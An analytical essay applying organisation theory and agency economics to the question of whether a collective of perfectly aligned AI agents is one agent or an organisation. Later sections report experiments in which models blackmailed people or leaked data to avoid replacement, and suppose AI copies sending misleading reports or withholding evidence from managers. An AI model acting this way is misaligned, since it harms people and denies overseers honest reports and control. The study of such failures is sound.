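# Is a collective of perfectly aligned AI agents one agent or an organisation?

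## What separates an organisation from an agent

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that divide a task among themselves, exchange messages and combine their results. The members are often instances of one model, which means separate running processes that use the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). People form organisations such as firms and government departments to do large amounts of work together, and much of what happens inside these organisations happens because their members want different things. Employees look after their careers, departments compete for budget, and people resign. AI agents need not do any of this. If every member of a group of AI agents wanted exactly the same thing, the group might still be an organisation, though an unusually harmonious one, or it might be a single agent running in many places at once. The word "collective"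 covers both possibilities.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, comes close to the single-agent answer in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a company in which AIs do every job, including that of chief executive. At Google, for example, Sundar Pichai cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but the company could replace its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of him, running as many as it had chips for. Patel argues that everyone in such a firm would work only for its bottom line. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies of itself and reabsorb what they had learned, and the copies would share their internal representations directly instead of writing messages. The firm would "look from the outside like a unified intelligence".

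Patel's firm is unified because its members want the same things and know the same things. A developer could give agents the same goals without giving them the same knowledge. Patel is only "25% sure" that his picture roughly describes how such firms will work. He expects the conflict between the firm and its outside shareholders to get worse, since the AI staff would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. He even considers that the firm might give more capital and computing power to departments that perform better, which sounds much like an organisation.

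Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more guarded suggestion in an earlier essay, *AGIs as collectives*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Ngo expects developers who have trained one to copy it many times to get more work out of it, and to let the copies share what they find out. If the copies cooperate, they can do more than any one of them, and it might then be "useful to think of the whole collective as one AGI". He compares this with how humanity must look to chimpanzees, whose trouble came from millions of humans with a common culture rather than from one clever human.

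"Useful to think of" is weaker than "is", and Ngo gives reasons for distinguishing a collective from a single AGI. He expects a collective to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence, because its members may have different goals. Perfect agreement on goals would remove that reason, but not another difference he describes. The members of a collective need structures and norms for sharing information, which they can redesign, whereas the modules inside a single AGI are rigidly fitted to one another during training.

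*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), avoids distinguishing individuals from collectives by defining its threshold for superintelligence in terms of performance. A single system must outdo large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and it may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. This definition works well enough for measuring capability, but it is less useful for finding out whether the members of a collective can check one another's work.

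*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, disagrees with Patel and argues that any group of agents with a goal must solve the same set of organising problems, whatever its members are made of. As evidence, it takes an existing catalogue of failures, based on 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent AI systems, and sorts them almost perfectly into those problems. That is a reason to take organisation theory seriously for today's systems. But most failures will fit into broad categories, and the exercise cannot show which of the problems would remain if the members all had the same interests.

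### Agents and organisations

An agent is a system that represents its situation, has goals, and uses that representation to pursue them. A person who handles insurance claims is an agent. So is an AI system that notices a claim is missing a receipt and writes to the customer for it because it is trying to settle the claim. The definition sets no limit on size or the number of parts. A chess program that runs on a thousand processors is still one player, so the number of processes does not determine the number of agents.

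An organisation is a lasting arrangement that coordinates several agents through roles, rules and communication. Neither this definition nor the one used by Herbert Simon, a founder of the modern study of organisations, includes conflict. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) quotes his working definition as "the pattern of communications and relations among a group of human beings", including the processes by which they make and carry out decisions.

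A later definition, by Simon and the organisation theorist James March, does bring in conflict. It describes organisations as systems of "coordinated action among individuals and groups whose preferences, information, interests or knowledge differ". *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?* (Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig, 2014) takes this definition as its starting point. Only one of these differences is required, so a group whose members all came to want the same thing would still fit the definition if their information or knowledge differed. The group would no longer need to convert conflict into cooperation, the first of the tasks that March and Simon go on to list, but it would still need to mobilise resources and coordinate effort.

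How much of an organisation remains when its members are perfectly aligned depends on what organisations are mainly for, and the literature is divided on this. *Modeling Social Organizations as Communication Networks* (2017) sorts the economics of organisation structure into two families of models. In one, managers and subordinates have conflicting goals, and the structure exists to limit the harm this causes. In the other, the structure exists because information is limited. An extreme version of this second view holds that without such limits, nobody would need an organisation for coordination, because each agent could act independently and still do what was best for all. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, finds a similar division between March and Simon, with Simon asking why organisations are more rational than their members and March asking why they are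 less so.

Gibbons thinks March and Simon both had a point, but if he had to choose, he would pick March's question as more useful for understanding real organisations. That preference probably does not carry over to AI, where it would imply that perfect agreement removes most of what makes organisations behave as they do. The real organisations Gibbons has in mind all consist of people, who always have some conflict of interest, so they are weak evidence about a group that has none. Simon's reason for organising, as *Artificial Organisations* (2026) restates it, is that individuals cannot solve complex problems alone because their attention, memory and computing capacity are limited. This applies to AI agents too, though their limits may be much higher than a person's.

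### Conflict, politics and the option to leave

An insurance company's claims department might have 100 employees: 80 handlers who decide whether to pay a claim and how much, 12 auditors who re-examine a sample of those decisions, and 8 managers who distribute the work and settle disagreements. Many of the managers' problems arise because the staff have interests of their own.

Economists call it a principal-agent conflict when someone delegates a task to a person who has different goals and whose work they cannot fully observe. "Agent" here means anyone who acts on another's behalf. For example, managers want careful decisions, but a handler who earns a bonus for every closed file wants to close files. A manager who sees only the result cannot easily tell a careful decision from a hasty one.

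Internal politics is the effort members spend on influencing decisions in their own favour. If managers are thinking of cutting the audit team, the auditors have a reason to report every trivial error, and the handlers have a reason to play down serious ones. Richard Cyert and March, whose 1963 book Gibbons discusses, expected this sort of bias wherever different parts of an organisation hold different information relevant to a decision. They also expected the people who receive this information to learn to discount it. March called the executive a "political broker" who cannot end the conflict just by paying everybody and announcing a common goal.

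Exit is a member's ability to leave the group or withdraw its work. Puranam and colleagues describe employees who do not necessarily care about the company's final goal but who, in return for inducements, do what it asks within a "zone of indifference". A handler whose work falls outside that zone can resign, or stay and do less, so the insurer has to consider both possibilities whenever it sets pay or gives an unpopular order.

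### What perfect alignment means

In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to the fit between what an AI system does and what its developers or users want. Here it refers to agreement among the members of a collective, which are perfectly aligned when they all rank outcomes in the same way. An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, including who ends up with what. The members must also rank gambles with known odds in the same way, because otherwise they could agree about every certain outcome and still disagree about how much risk to take.

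Members who rank outcomes the same way can still favour different actions if their beliefs differ. Suppose an insurance policy covers water damage from a burst pipe but not from rising groundwater. A claims handler and an auditor both want the claim settled correctly, and both consider a wrong payment as bad as a wrong refusal. The handler has seen photographs of the cellar and puts the probability of a burst pipe at 80%. The auditor has seen only the local groundwater records and puts it at 30%. The handler will therefore recommend payment, and the auditor will recommend refusal. They might well agree if they pooled their evidence, but perfect alignment doesn't ensure that they will pool it.

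Perfect alignment does not imply good goals, either. A hundred agents that all wanted to cheat the policyholders would satisfy the definition.

Copying an agent does not guarantee perfect alignment between the copies. Genewein and colleagues count lossless replication among the advantages of digital intelligence, since a computer can copy an AI's code together with its memory, its "lifetime experience". Suppose two such copies, A and B, each have the goal "I get the credit for this claim", and only one of them can get it. They rank the two possible outcomes in opposite order, even though their code and memory are identical, because "I" refers to whichever copy is using it. If A finds a document that would help B settle the claim first, A has a reason to keep quiet about it.

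A goal like this one is self-referring because its content includes the agent that holds it. A shared goal is the same outcome for every member, such as "this claim gets a correct settlement". If A and B have that goal instead, the conflict disappears, because neither cares which of them finds the document or gets the credit.

The distinction exposes a gap in Patel's argument. Copies of one excellent manager would all have that manager's skill and judgement, but whether they would compete depends on what the manager wanted. If Google copied someone whose ambition was to run Google, it would have 30,000 middle managers who each wanted to run it. Patel could answer that developers will choose the goals of their AI staff and will have no reason to choose self-referring ones. That may be true, but the absence of conflict would then come from the choice of goals rather than from the copying.

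### Plato's city and Aristotle's reply

The dispute goes back at least to Plato, whose *Republic* traces divisions in a city to disagreement over the words "mine" and "not mine". In the best-ordered city, the greatest number of people apply these words in the same way to the same thing. Such a city comes nearest to being like a single person, whose whole body feels it when a finger is hurt, so that we say the person has a pain in the finger. Aristotle replied in *Politics* that a city must contain many people, and that if it is unified too far it becomes a family, then an individual, and is no longer a city. He added that a family is more self-sufficient than an individual and a city more than a family, so anyone who wants self-sufficiency should want less unity. He also denied that people are united just because they all say "mine" at the same moment. The two copies support this point, since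 they quarrel because each says "mine" of the same credit. His first objection, that too much unity destroys a city, has less force for AI, because a developer may be quite content to find that a hundred processes have become one agent.

### The same department with 100 AI agents

Suppose the insurer replaces its 100 employees with 100 AI agents, all instances of one model, in the same jobs. They share one goal, that every claim is settled correctly, and have no goals about themselves. They draw no pay, have no careers to protect and cannot leave for another employer. Each still works from its own files. A handler sees the claims a manager has sent it, and an auditor sees the sample under review.

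To find out what is left of the organisation, we can go through the problems that any organisation has to solve. Puranam and colleagues define an organisation as a system of several agents with identifiable boundaries and a goal of its own, to which the members' efforts are expected to contribute. They argue that every organisation faces four problems.

| Problem | With 100 people | With 100 perfectly aligned AI agents |
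|---|---|---|
| Task division | Splitting the work into assessment, payment and audit | Remains |
| Task allocation | Deciding who takes which claim, by experience and workload | Remains, though experience matters less when all have the same skills |
| Reward provision | Pay, promotion and recognition, to keep staff and get them to do their tasks | Falls away |
| Information provision | Getting an auditor's finding to the handler who needs it | Remains as long as members work from separate files |

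A collective can lack a reward scheme and still be an organisation if its members are not self-interested. Puranam and colleagues hold that an organisation must have a solution to all four problems, including rewards. But they derive the need for rewards from the assumption that members are self-interested, and they require inducements only where members need motivating.

The other three problems make the AI department look much like an organisation, provided that the 100 instances are several agents. The definition assumes this, and the three problems cannot establish it, because they also arise within a single agent. Someone who settles claims alone also divides the work into steps and has to remember in the afternoon what she read in the morning. The insurer may not have to choose between the two descriptions, since some philosophers hold that a corporation is both an organisation and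 an agent.

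## Removing conflicts of interest and the option to leave

The insurer's AI department doesn't need rewards, which human firms use to encourage careful work and keep people from resigning. Economists treat these as separate conditions in their standard model of delegation. Putting made-up numbers into the model shows what each condition costs an employer, and how much the employer would save with agents that shared its goal.

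### What a conflict of interest costs

The model has an owner, who delegates a task, and a worker, who either makes an effort or doesn't. The owner sees whether the task succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. Success proves little about effort, because careless workers are sometimes lucky and careful ones sometimes fail. The best the owner can do is pay more for success than for failure. Duke University's *Agency problems* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the two conditions that such a contract must satisfy:

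- Participation: the worker's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, must be at least as much as the worker could get elsewhere.
- Incentive compatibility: the worker's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, must be at least as much as the expected pay from shirking.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the owner and failure is worth nothing. Effort costs the worker 10 and raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The worker has an outside option, such as another job, worth 5. Pay cannot be negative, so the owner cannot fine a worker who fails. Both care only about their average payoff.

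If the owner pays a wage *w* for success and nothing for failure, a worker who tries gets 0.8*w* − 10 on average, and a worker who shirks gets 0.4*w*. Participation requires 0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 5, or a wage of at least 18.75, while incentive compatibility requires 0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w*, or at least 25. The owner therefore has to pay 25, and keeps 0.8 × (100 − 25) = 60 on average. The worker is left with 10, twice the value of the outside option. Economists call this an efficiency wage, which *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes as a high wage for cases where incentive compatibility is especially important. If the owner instead paid a flat 5 and accepted shirking, the owner would keep only 40 − 5 = 35.

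If the owner could observe effort, the owner would not need to pay for results that depend partly on luck. The owner would offer 15 for making the effort (10 to cover its cost and 5 to match the outside option) and keep 80 − 15 = 65.

Now suppose the worker is an AI agent that shares the owner's goal of maximising the task's value minus the cost of doing it. Effort yields 80 − 10 = 70, compared with 40 without effort, so the agent makes the effort for no wage. The owner still pays the cost of 10, which might consist of computing time and electricity. But the agent has no outside option for the owner to match, so the owner keeps 70.

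Half of the improvement from 60 to 70 comes from no longer having to discourage shirking, and half from no longer having to match the worker's outside option. The second half may not be a real gain. If the agent's hardware could earn 5 on another job, the owner gives up that 5 by using it here, so alignment adds only 5. The worker's outside option has then been replaced by the owner's option to use the hardware elsewhere.

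In all these cases the worker makes the effort and the combined gain of owner and worker is 70, so the conflict of interest only affects how they split the money. If effort cost 25 instead of 10, the conflict would also prevent useful work. The owner would have to pay 62.5 for success and would keep 30 on average. Paying a flat 5 for careless work would leave 35, so the owner would choose that, even though effort would add 40 to the average result. An aligned agent would make the effort, and the owner would keep 80 − 25 = 55.

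*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the classic account of such losses, divides the costs of delegation, or agency costs, into three parts. The first is monitoring costs, which are what the owner spends on keeping the worker in line, whether through direct observation or through budget limits, operating rules and pay policies. In the original example, the owner would spend up to 5 to observe effort, because that is the difference between 65 and 60.

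Bonding costs are what the worker spends to guarantee good behaviour or to ensure that the owner is compensated for bad behaviour. If the worker in the example could put down a deposit, the owner could pay 20 for success and take 5 for failure. The gap of 25 would still make effort worthwhile, and the owner would keep 65 without observing anything. The example rules out deposits because many workers could not afford one or would dislike the risk.

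Residual loss is the harm that remains after sensible amounts of monitoring and bonding, because the worker's decisions still differ from those best for the owner. In the version where effort costs 25, the owner keeps 35 when effort is hidden and would keep 50 if it were visible, so the residual loss is 15.

Jensen and Meckling expected agency costs in every cooperative effort, even those where nobody is in charge, such as the writing of their own paper. This is because people who each maximise their own utility will not always act in one another's interests. The members of a perfectly aligned collective all maximise the same thing, so the collective would have no agency costs in this sense.

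A perfectly aligned collective would still need some monitoring. The 12 auditors in the claims department discourage handlers from rushing, which aligned handlers wouldn't do anyway. But the auditors also find honest mistakes, such as a refusal by a handler who never saw the photographs of the cellar. A wrong refusal looks the same in the records whether laziness or missing evidence caused it, so an insurer that only counts errors cannot tell how many alignment would prevent.

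Jensen and Meckling also argued that a company is not a single agent, writing that "The firm is not an individual". They described it as a legal fiction where many contracts meet, and its behaviour as the result of a process that balances individuals' conflicting objectives. They compared it to a market. Nobody thinks the wheat market has intentions, and they considered it an error to attribute intentions to a company. But a perfectly aligned collective has no conflicting objectives to balance. That does not prove that the collective is an individual, but anyone who denies it will need a different argument, perhaps one based on the members' separate information.

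### Why aligned members have no use for exit

In the example, an owner who prevents workers from leaving, instead of aligning them, saves money only if effort is also visible. Without an outside option, a wage of only 12.5 is enough to make the worker participate, but the worker will still shirk for anything less than 25.

| Situation | Owner pays | Owner keeps | Worker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
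| Hidden effort, worker can leave | 25 for success | 60 | 10 |
| Hidden effort, worker cannot leave | 25 for success | 60 | 10 |
| Visible effort, worker can leave | 15 for effort | 65 | 5 |
| Visible effort, worker cannot leave | 10 for effort | 70 | 0 |
| Shared goal | 10 to cover the cost of effort | 70 | No separate gain |

In the last two rows, the owner gets the same result. An owner who judges by output alone could therefore mistake an agent that is constantly watched and has nowhere else to go for one that wants what the owner wants. The two agents would behave differently once the watching stopped.

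When everyone shares a goal, the owner doesn't have to prevent anyone from leaving. A perfectly aligned member would leave only if it thought leaving served that goal, and anyone who agreed would also want it to leave. A claims agent and its manager might still disagree about whether the agent would be more useful in the fraud team, but they can try to settle that by comparing evidence.

An aligned member also cannot bargain by threatening to leave. An employee who says "promote me or I resign" has some power if they would rather resign than stay in the same job. But if an agent's only goal is that claims are settled correctly, carrying out such a threat would harm that goal, unless leaving was a good idea anyway. The manager can therefore ignore the threat, and the agent has no reason to make it.

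Perfectly aligned agents therefore have no use for the option to leave, but removing that option does not make agents aligned. Copies of an agent that each want things for themselves would still compete, even if none of them could leave.

### What leaders learn from departures

People who resign inform their leaders as well as restraining them. If 10 of the insurer's 80 claims handlers quit the same team within a month, the managers know something is wrong with that team, even if nobody has told them what.

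The economist Albert Hirschman made this point about organisations in general in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Management learns of its failings when dissatisfied customers or members leave (exit) or complain (voice). Both can prompt a search for causes and remedies. Exit is more impersonal because it informs a firm of success and failure through "a set of statistics", as Hirschman writes in a passage quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had treated exit as generally free of cost, except where people feel loyalty, and voice as typically taking time, effort and perhaps money.

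A perfectly aligned collective has only voice, at least among its members. Voice probably works better there than in a human firm, where an employee may keep quiet for fear of annoying the boss or exaggerate a problem to get a bigger budget. An aligned agent has neither motive, and it would have reason to report a problem whenever doing so helped the shared goal more than sending the message hindered it.

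But an agent can only report a problem that it has recognised, and self-interest helps people to recognise some problems. Suppose that a badly designed intake form sends handlers hundreds of claims with documents missing. Human handlers get fed up with chasing the documents and some of them leave, which can draw managers' attention to a problem that nobody had thought to measure. AI agents might chase documents patiently for years, each doing its best with the files it receives and hiding nothing from the managers. The managers could measure how often claims need extra documents, but they would have to think of measuring it.

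The insurer would keep getting some information of this kind, because its customers could still leave. Policyholders who had waited three months for a decision would switch to another insurer, however contented the agents were. This works only as long as there is another insurer they can use.

### How large an aligned firm could become

The computer scientist Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that firms would grow far beyond their present size if all delegation became cheaper. Growth benefits companies in several ways, such as by spreading their fixed costs over more output. However, the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, and at some point it outweighs the benefits of size. Dai considers a company whose workers are all AGIs aligned to its chief executive, and expects it to avoid almost all of the coordination costs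 that result from differences in values. Examples of these costs include auditing, expensive ways of signalling quality, and trades that never happen because one side knows more than the other. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarising the post for a newsletter, replied that AGI would remove principal-agent problems but not the problems that arise because different parts of a company know different things. Dai answered that economists use "asymmetric information" more narrowly, for cases where people with different values cannot trust each other's answers. For example, a monopolist would like to charge each buyer slightly less than the product is worth to that buyer, but buyers would understate that value if asked. The monopolist therefore sets a single price and loses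 some sales that would have benefited both sides. Copies of one AGI could ask each other and get honest answers. Dai accepted that moving information around would still take resources, but thought it would take far fewer.

Shah was less sure. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complicated for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. If explaining the full plan to everyone takes too much effort, even aligned agents may do best to work without knowing it. A simple count supports his doubt. Doubling a department from 100 members to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other, from 4,950 to 19,900, whether or not the members share a goal.

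Dai replied with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. A company with fully aligned staff could let each division run like a separate firm, while the chief executive looked only for the rare cases where coordinating them would be worthwhile. Few people would then need to know the full plan. Shah objected that divisions of one company succeed or fail together, so the company could no longer judge them by which ones survived. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts for each division, so that the company could close one that lost money. Shah thought this a good point, but he had imagined each division becoming the only supplier in its field, which would leave the company with no alternative to an inefficient division.

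Shah's worry is close to Hirschman's. When a division has no competitors, the divisions that depend on it cannot show that it is doing badly by taking their business elsewhere. Separate accounts help only if internal prices reflect what an efficient supplier would charge. Nobody knows that price when there is only one supplier, so its accounts may look healthy even if it is doing badly. Honest managers would not solve this, since they would not know the price either.

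The exchange left Shah more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than other coordination problems. Neither Shah nor Dai had measured this. Their evidence was Shah's own experience and lists of what goes wrong in human firms, where many of the problems do seem to come from conflicting interests. Dai also mentioned that many intellectuals had once believed, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, which is a reason for caution.

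In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that an AI whose modules have no preferences of their own would avoid many of the inefficiencies of human enterprises. He adds that it could also keep secrets better, because it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. Outsiders as well as managers therefore lose information when nobody leaves.

### Copies that accept deletion

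Wanting to stay alive is a stronger form of self-interest than wanting to leave a job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) considers what a group could do if its members did not insist on staying alive. The members are emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic individual human brains closely enough to do a person's work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Biologists use the term more strictly.

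Self-sacrifice is valuable to the group because software is easy to copy and delete. People's productivity varies a lot as they get tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most productive, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity several times for work that takes less than an hour. The group could also test different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the most successful as a template for the next generation, and delete the others. Emulations with an ordinary concern for themselves would rather escape than be deleted.

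Shulman gives two reasons why members might agree to be deleted and replaced by last night's copy. First, they may believe that a person lives on in a sufficiently similar successor, and so regard the replacement as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Second, members may care more about something else than about their own survival, as a soldier may be willing to die for a country.

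These attitudes affect conflict inside the group differently. The soldier's goal is shared, and any copy of the soldier can serve it. The member with a generous idea of survival still has a goal about itself, although it now counts more than one body or program as "I". Shulman points out that the survey question concerned a person's successors, not copies that exist side by side. A copy might expect to live on in its own replacement without caring about its siblings, and two such siblings could fight over which of them gets a replacement.

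Shulman argues that even a selfish original would want to prevent conflict between its copies. If emulation A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, it will probably get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other. A therefore has a reason to change their goals in advance. This could prevent the quarrel over credit between two identical copies, if the original foresees the problem and can change what its copies want.

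The copies might come to differ later because they would have different experiences. Shulman suggests testing a saved emulation exhaustively, with staged situations and direct inspection of its software, until its loyalties are clear. Each working copy would then run for a limited time before a fresh copy of the tested version replaced it. This way, a superorganism could staff a bureaucracy, police force or army of any size with members whose values stayed the same. Shulman thinks such groups would outcompete emulations that look after themselves, unless a global authority prevented it.

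Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain and that groups can often do without them. He observed that successful species and human organisations achieve much more loyalty within small groups, such as families or teams, than within large ones. He also doubted that values can be stored in a small file, separate from the rest of a mind. If parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

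Limited lifetimes would reduce drift, but Hanson thinks they would also reduce innovation. An emulation that has worked on one kind of task for a long time gets better at it, and there may be no easy way to merge what many specialists have learned into a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in that task. In the claims department, a handler that had spent a year on flood damage would be valuable because it had learned things the other copies had not, and resetting it would erase that knowledge.

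In the comments on the 2019 post, Dai expected this problem to be less serious for AGI than for emulations. An emulation has a particular person's talents and values, so a group that picks the best person for each task ends up with a mixture of values. Dai thought copies of an AGI could probably specialise while remaining aligned. Dai and Hanson therefore disagree mainly about whether a mind can learn new skills without changing its goals. For AI systems, experiments could at least partly answer this question, but neither of them had experimental evidence.

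Hanson also argues that contracts, property rights and trade would provide most of what Shulman wants at low cost. An emulation could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. A society of emulations would need property rights anyway to stop different lineages from stealing from each other, and extending those rights to copies of the same emulation would cost little more.

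The delegation example shows when he is likely to be right. When effort costs 10, an ordinary incentive contract gives the owner 60 out of a possible 70, and it may not be worth going to great lengths to create shared values for the remaining 10. When effort costs 25, the owner can get at most 35 out of a possible 55 from a contract. Contracts are a good substitute for alignment only when the bonus needed to make effort worthwhile is small compared with what effort adds.

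Most of these objections concern whether alignment is worthwhile, so they no longer apply once we assume that a collective is already perfectly aligned. One objection still applies. Hanson writes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", because many other factors affect coordination. Dai asked him what those factors were and got no answer, and gave this as a reason for remaining somewhat uncertain about the 2019 argument.

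### Conflicts of interest in today's systems

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that AI agents do have conflicting goals. It considers systems in which a supervisor agent splits up a task, gives the pieces to other agents and combines the results. The supervisor cannot observe everything its subordinates do. Each subordinate sees material that the supervisor has not seen, and it might not reveal its reasoning. The supervisor's context window, the amount of text a language model can take in at once, may also be too small for all the agents' notes.

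Rauba and colleagues argue that these differences in information are harmless by themselves because fully aligned agents report truthfully. Their own account of the context window suggests that this is too optimistic, as does Shah's experience. If a supervisor has room for only a tenth of what its subordinates have found, honest subordinates still have to choose which tenth to send, and they may choose badly because they don't know what the others have found.

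Rauba and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that have a reason to hide things. They apply economists' distinction between moral hazard, where someone conceals what they do, as when a worker shirks, and adverse selection, where someone conceals what they are offering, as when a seller hides a used car's defects. AI safety researchers use the word "scheming" for an AI system that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They treat a schemer that is already working against its instructions as a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well until people trust it with more power as a case of adverse selection. Rauba and colleagues recommend economists' remedies for these problems, including better screening before deployment, audits triggered by unusual behaviour, and rewards that make honesty worthwhile.

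Rauba and colleagues' evidence that the goals conflict comes mostly from tests that set a model against people. They cite experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked confidential information when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The experiments were simulations that deliberately put the model in a conflict. They show that a model can work against its employer, but not that one instance will work against another in the same team. Rauba and colleagues themselves call it forward-looking to apply their argument to a supervisor and subordinates that are all language models.

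The experiments do give some reason to worry about teams of copies, because each copy's wish to avoid replacement is about itself. A subordinate that expects its supervisor to shut it down after a bad report has a motive to send a good one. A developer who wrongly assumed perfect alignment would have removed the safeguards against this. In the delegation example, the owner might mistake a self-interested worker for an aligned one and pay it nothing. A worker who could not leave would then shirk, and the owner would keep 40 instead of the 60 it would have had under an incentive contract.

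## Removing internal politics

An incentive contract can get people to work carefully on their tasks, but it does not stop them from trying to influence who gets which task, budget or promotion. If the insurer announces that it will close one of two regional claims teams, each team will spend working hours collecting evidence that it is the better one.

### Where politics in firms comes from

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March traced politics to the way firms acquire goals. They described a firm as a coalition of members with their own goals, such as managers, workers, shareholders and customers. The members bargain over what the firm should do but never fully reconcile these goals. They settle for results that everyone can accept, and they attend to conflicting goals at different times. For example, an insurer may tell its handlers to settle claims faster in spring,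 after customers complain about delays. In autumn, after the finance department complains about costs, it may tell them to check claims more strictly, without anyone having decided how much delay a given saving is worth.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), explain why internal politics would cause large losses even under an honest and wise chief executive. They use the term "influence costs" for the losses from internal politics and from the organisation's attempts to control it.

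Milgrom and Roberts argue that managers cannot credibly promise to ignore lobbying. Suppose managers announce that they will promote the most productive worker, because this motivates everybody. When the post falls vacant, they will do better to promote whoever is best qualified for it. Employees foresee this and polish their credentials when they could be doing their current work. Managers also depend on employees for information, often the same employees whom the decision will affect. When the US Congress decides on military spending, for example, it knows that the armed services may distort what they report, but it cannot separate career ambitions and rivalry between the services from real concerns about security.

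Influence costs include wasted time, bad decisions, and the losses caused by rules that firms adopt against lobbying. Promoting people by seniority, for example, puts less qualified people in important posts, and limiting contact between decision makers and the staff concerned leaves useful information unused. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) concludes that an efficient organisation limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to particular employees and little to the organisation.

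### What alignment removes and what it leaves

These costs all depend on members wanting something for themselves. If the insurer planned to close one of two teams of perfectly aligned AI agents, neither team would mind being chosen, as long as claims were still settled correctly. The managers could consult both teams and believe their answers. The managers would not need seniority rules or restrictions on who may talk to whom.

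Milgrom and Roberts consider a firm whose chief executive leaves the divisions alone except where coordinating them is worthwhile. They reject this arrangement for human firms because the mere existence of someone with the power to intervene gives every division a reason to lobby. Aligned divisions would have no such reason, which also strengthens Dai's case for very large firms run this way.

However, Milgrom and Roberts also describe a drawback of central authority that does not depend on lobbying: managers intervene when they shouldn't because they wrongly expect it to help. Their main example is Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect both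 that employees elsewhere in Tenneco envied Houston's generous pay and that executives thought they could cut it without much harm. Alignment would have removed the envy but would not have prevented the executives' mistake.

Even perfectly aligned agents can manipulate each other. Suppose a handler is convinced that its manager gives too much weight to groundwater maps. It might leave the map out of the file so that the claim is settled in the way the handler considers correct. The handler has the same goal as the manager and gains nothing for itself, but it still distorts the information the manager receives. Rauba and colleagues' claim that fully aligned agents report truthfully therefore holds only if the agents also trust each other's way of weighing evidence. If the manager shares the handler's goal and would draw the same conclusions from the same files, the handler has no reason to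 hide anything relevant.

### Three consistent agents, one inconsistent group

Honest agents can also disagree about facts, and then the group needs a way to decide. Voting seems the natural choice. Suppose a panel of three agents must decide whether the insurer should pay for a flooded cellar. The insurer owes the money if and only if a burst pipe caused the damage and the policy was in force that day. The agents have different files and vote as follows.

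| | Burst pipe? | Policy in force? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but by majority vote the panel holds that both conditions for payment are met and that the insurer should not pay. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars discovered it in courts with several judges, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed how general it is. In one of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each point passes by two votes to one. All three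 workers therefore oppose the sacrifice, yet a vote on the three points would commit them to it.

The dilemma doesn't depend on what anybody wants. The table would be the same even if the agents on the panel were perfectly aligned and honest about everything.

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members that has to judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. The members' own judgements are complete (they accept each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from the propositions they accept). No procedure can produce group judgements that are also complete, consistent and deductively closed while meeting all of these conditions:

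- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such judgements by the members.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their judgements with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

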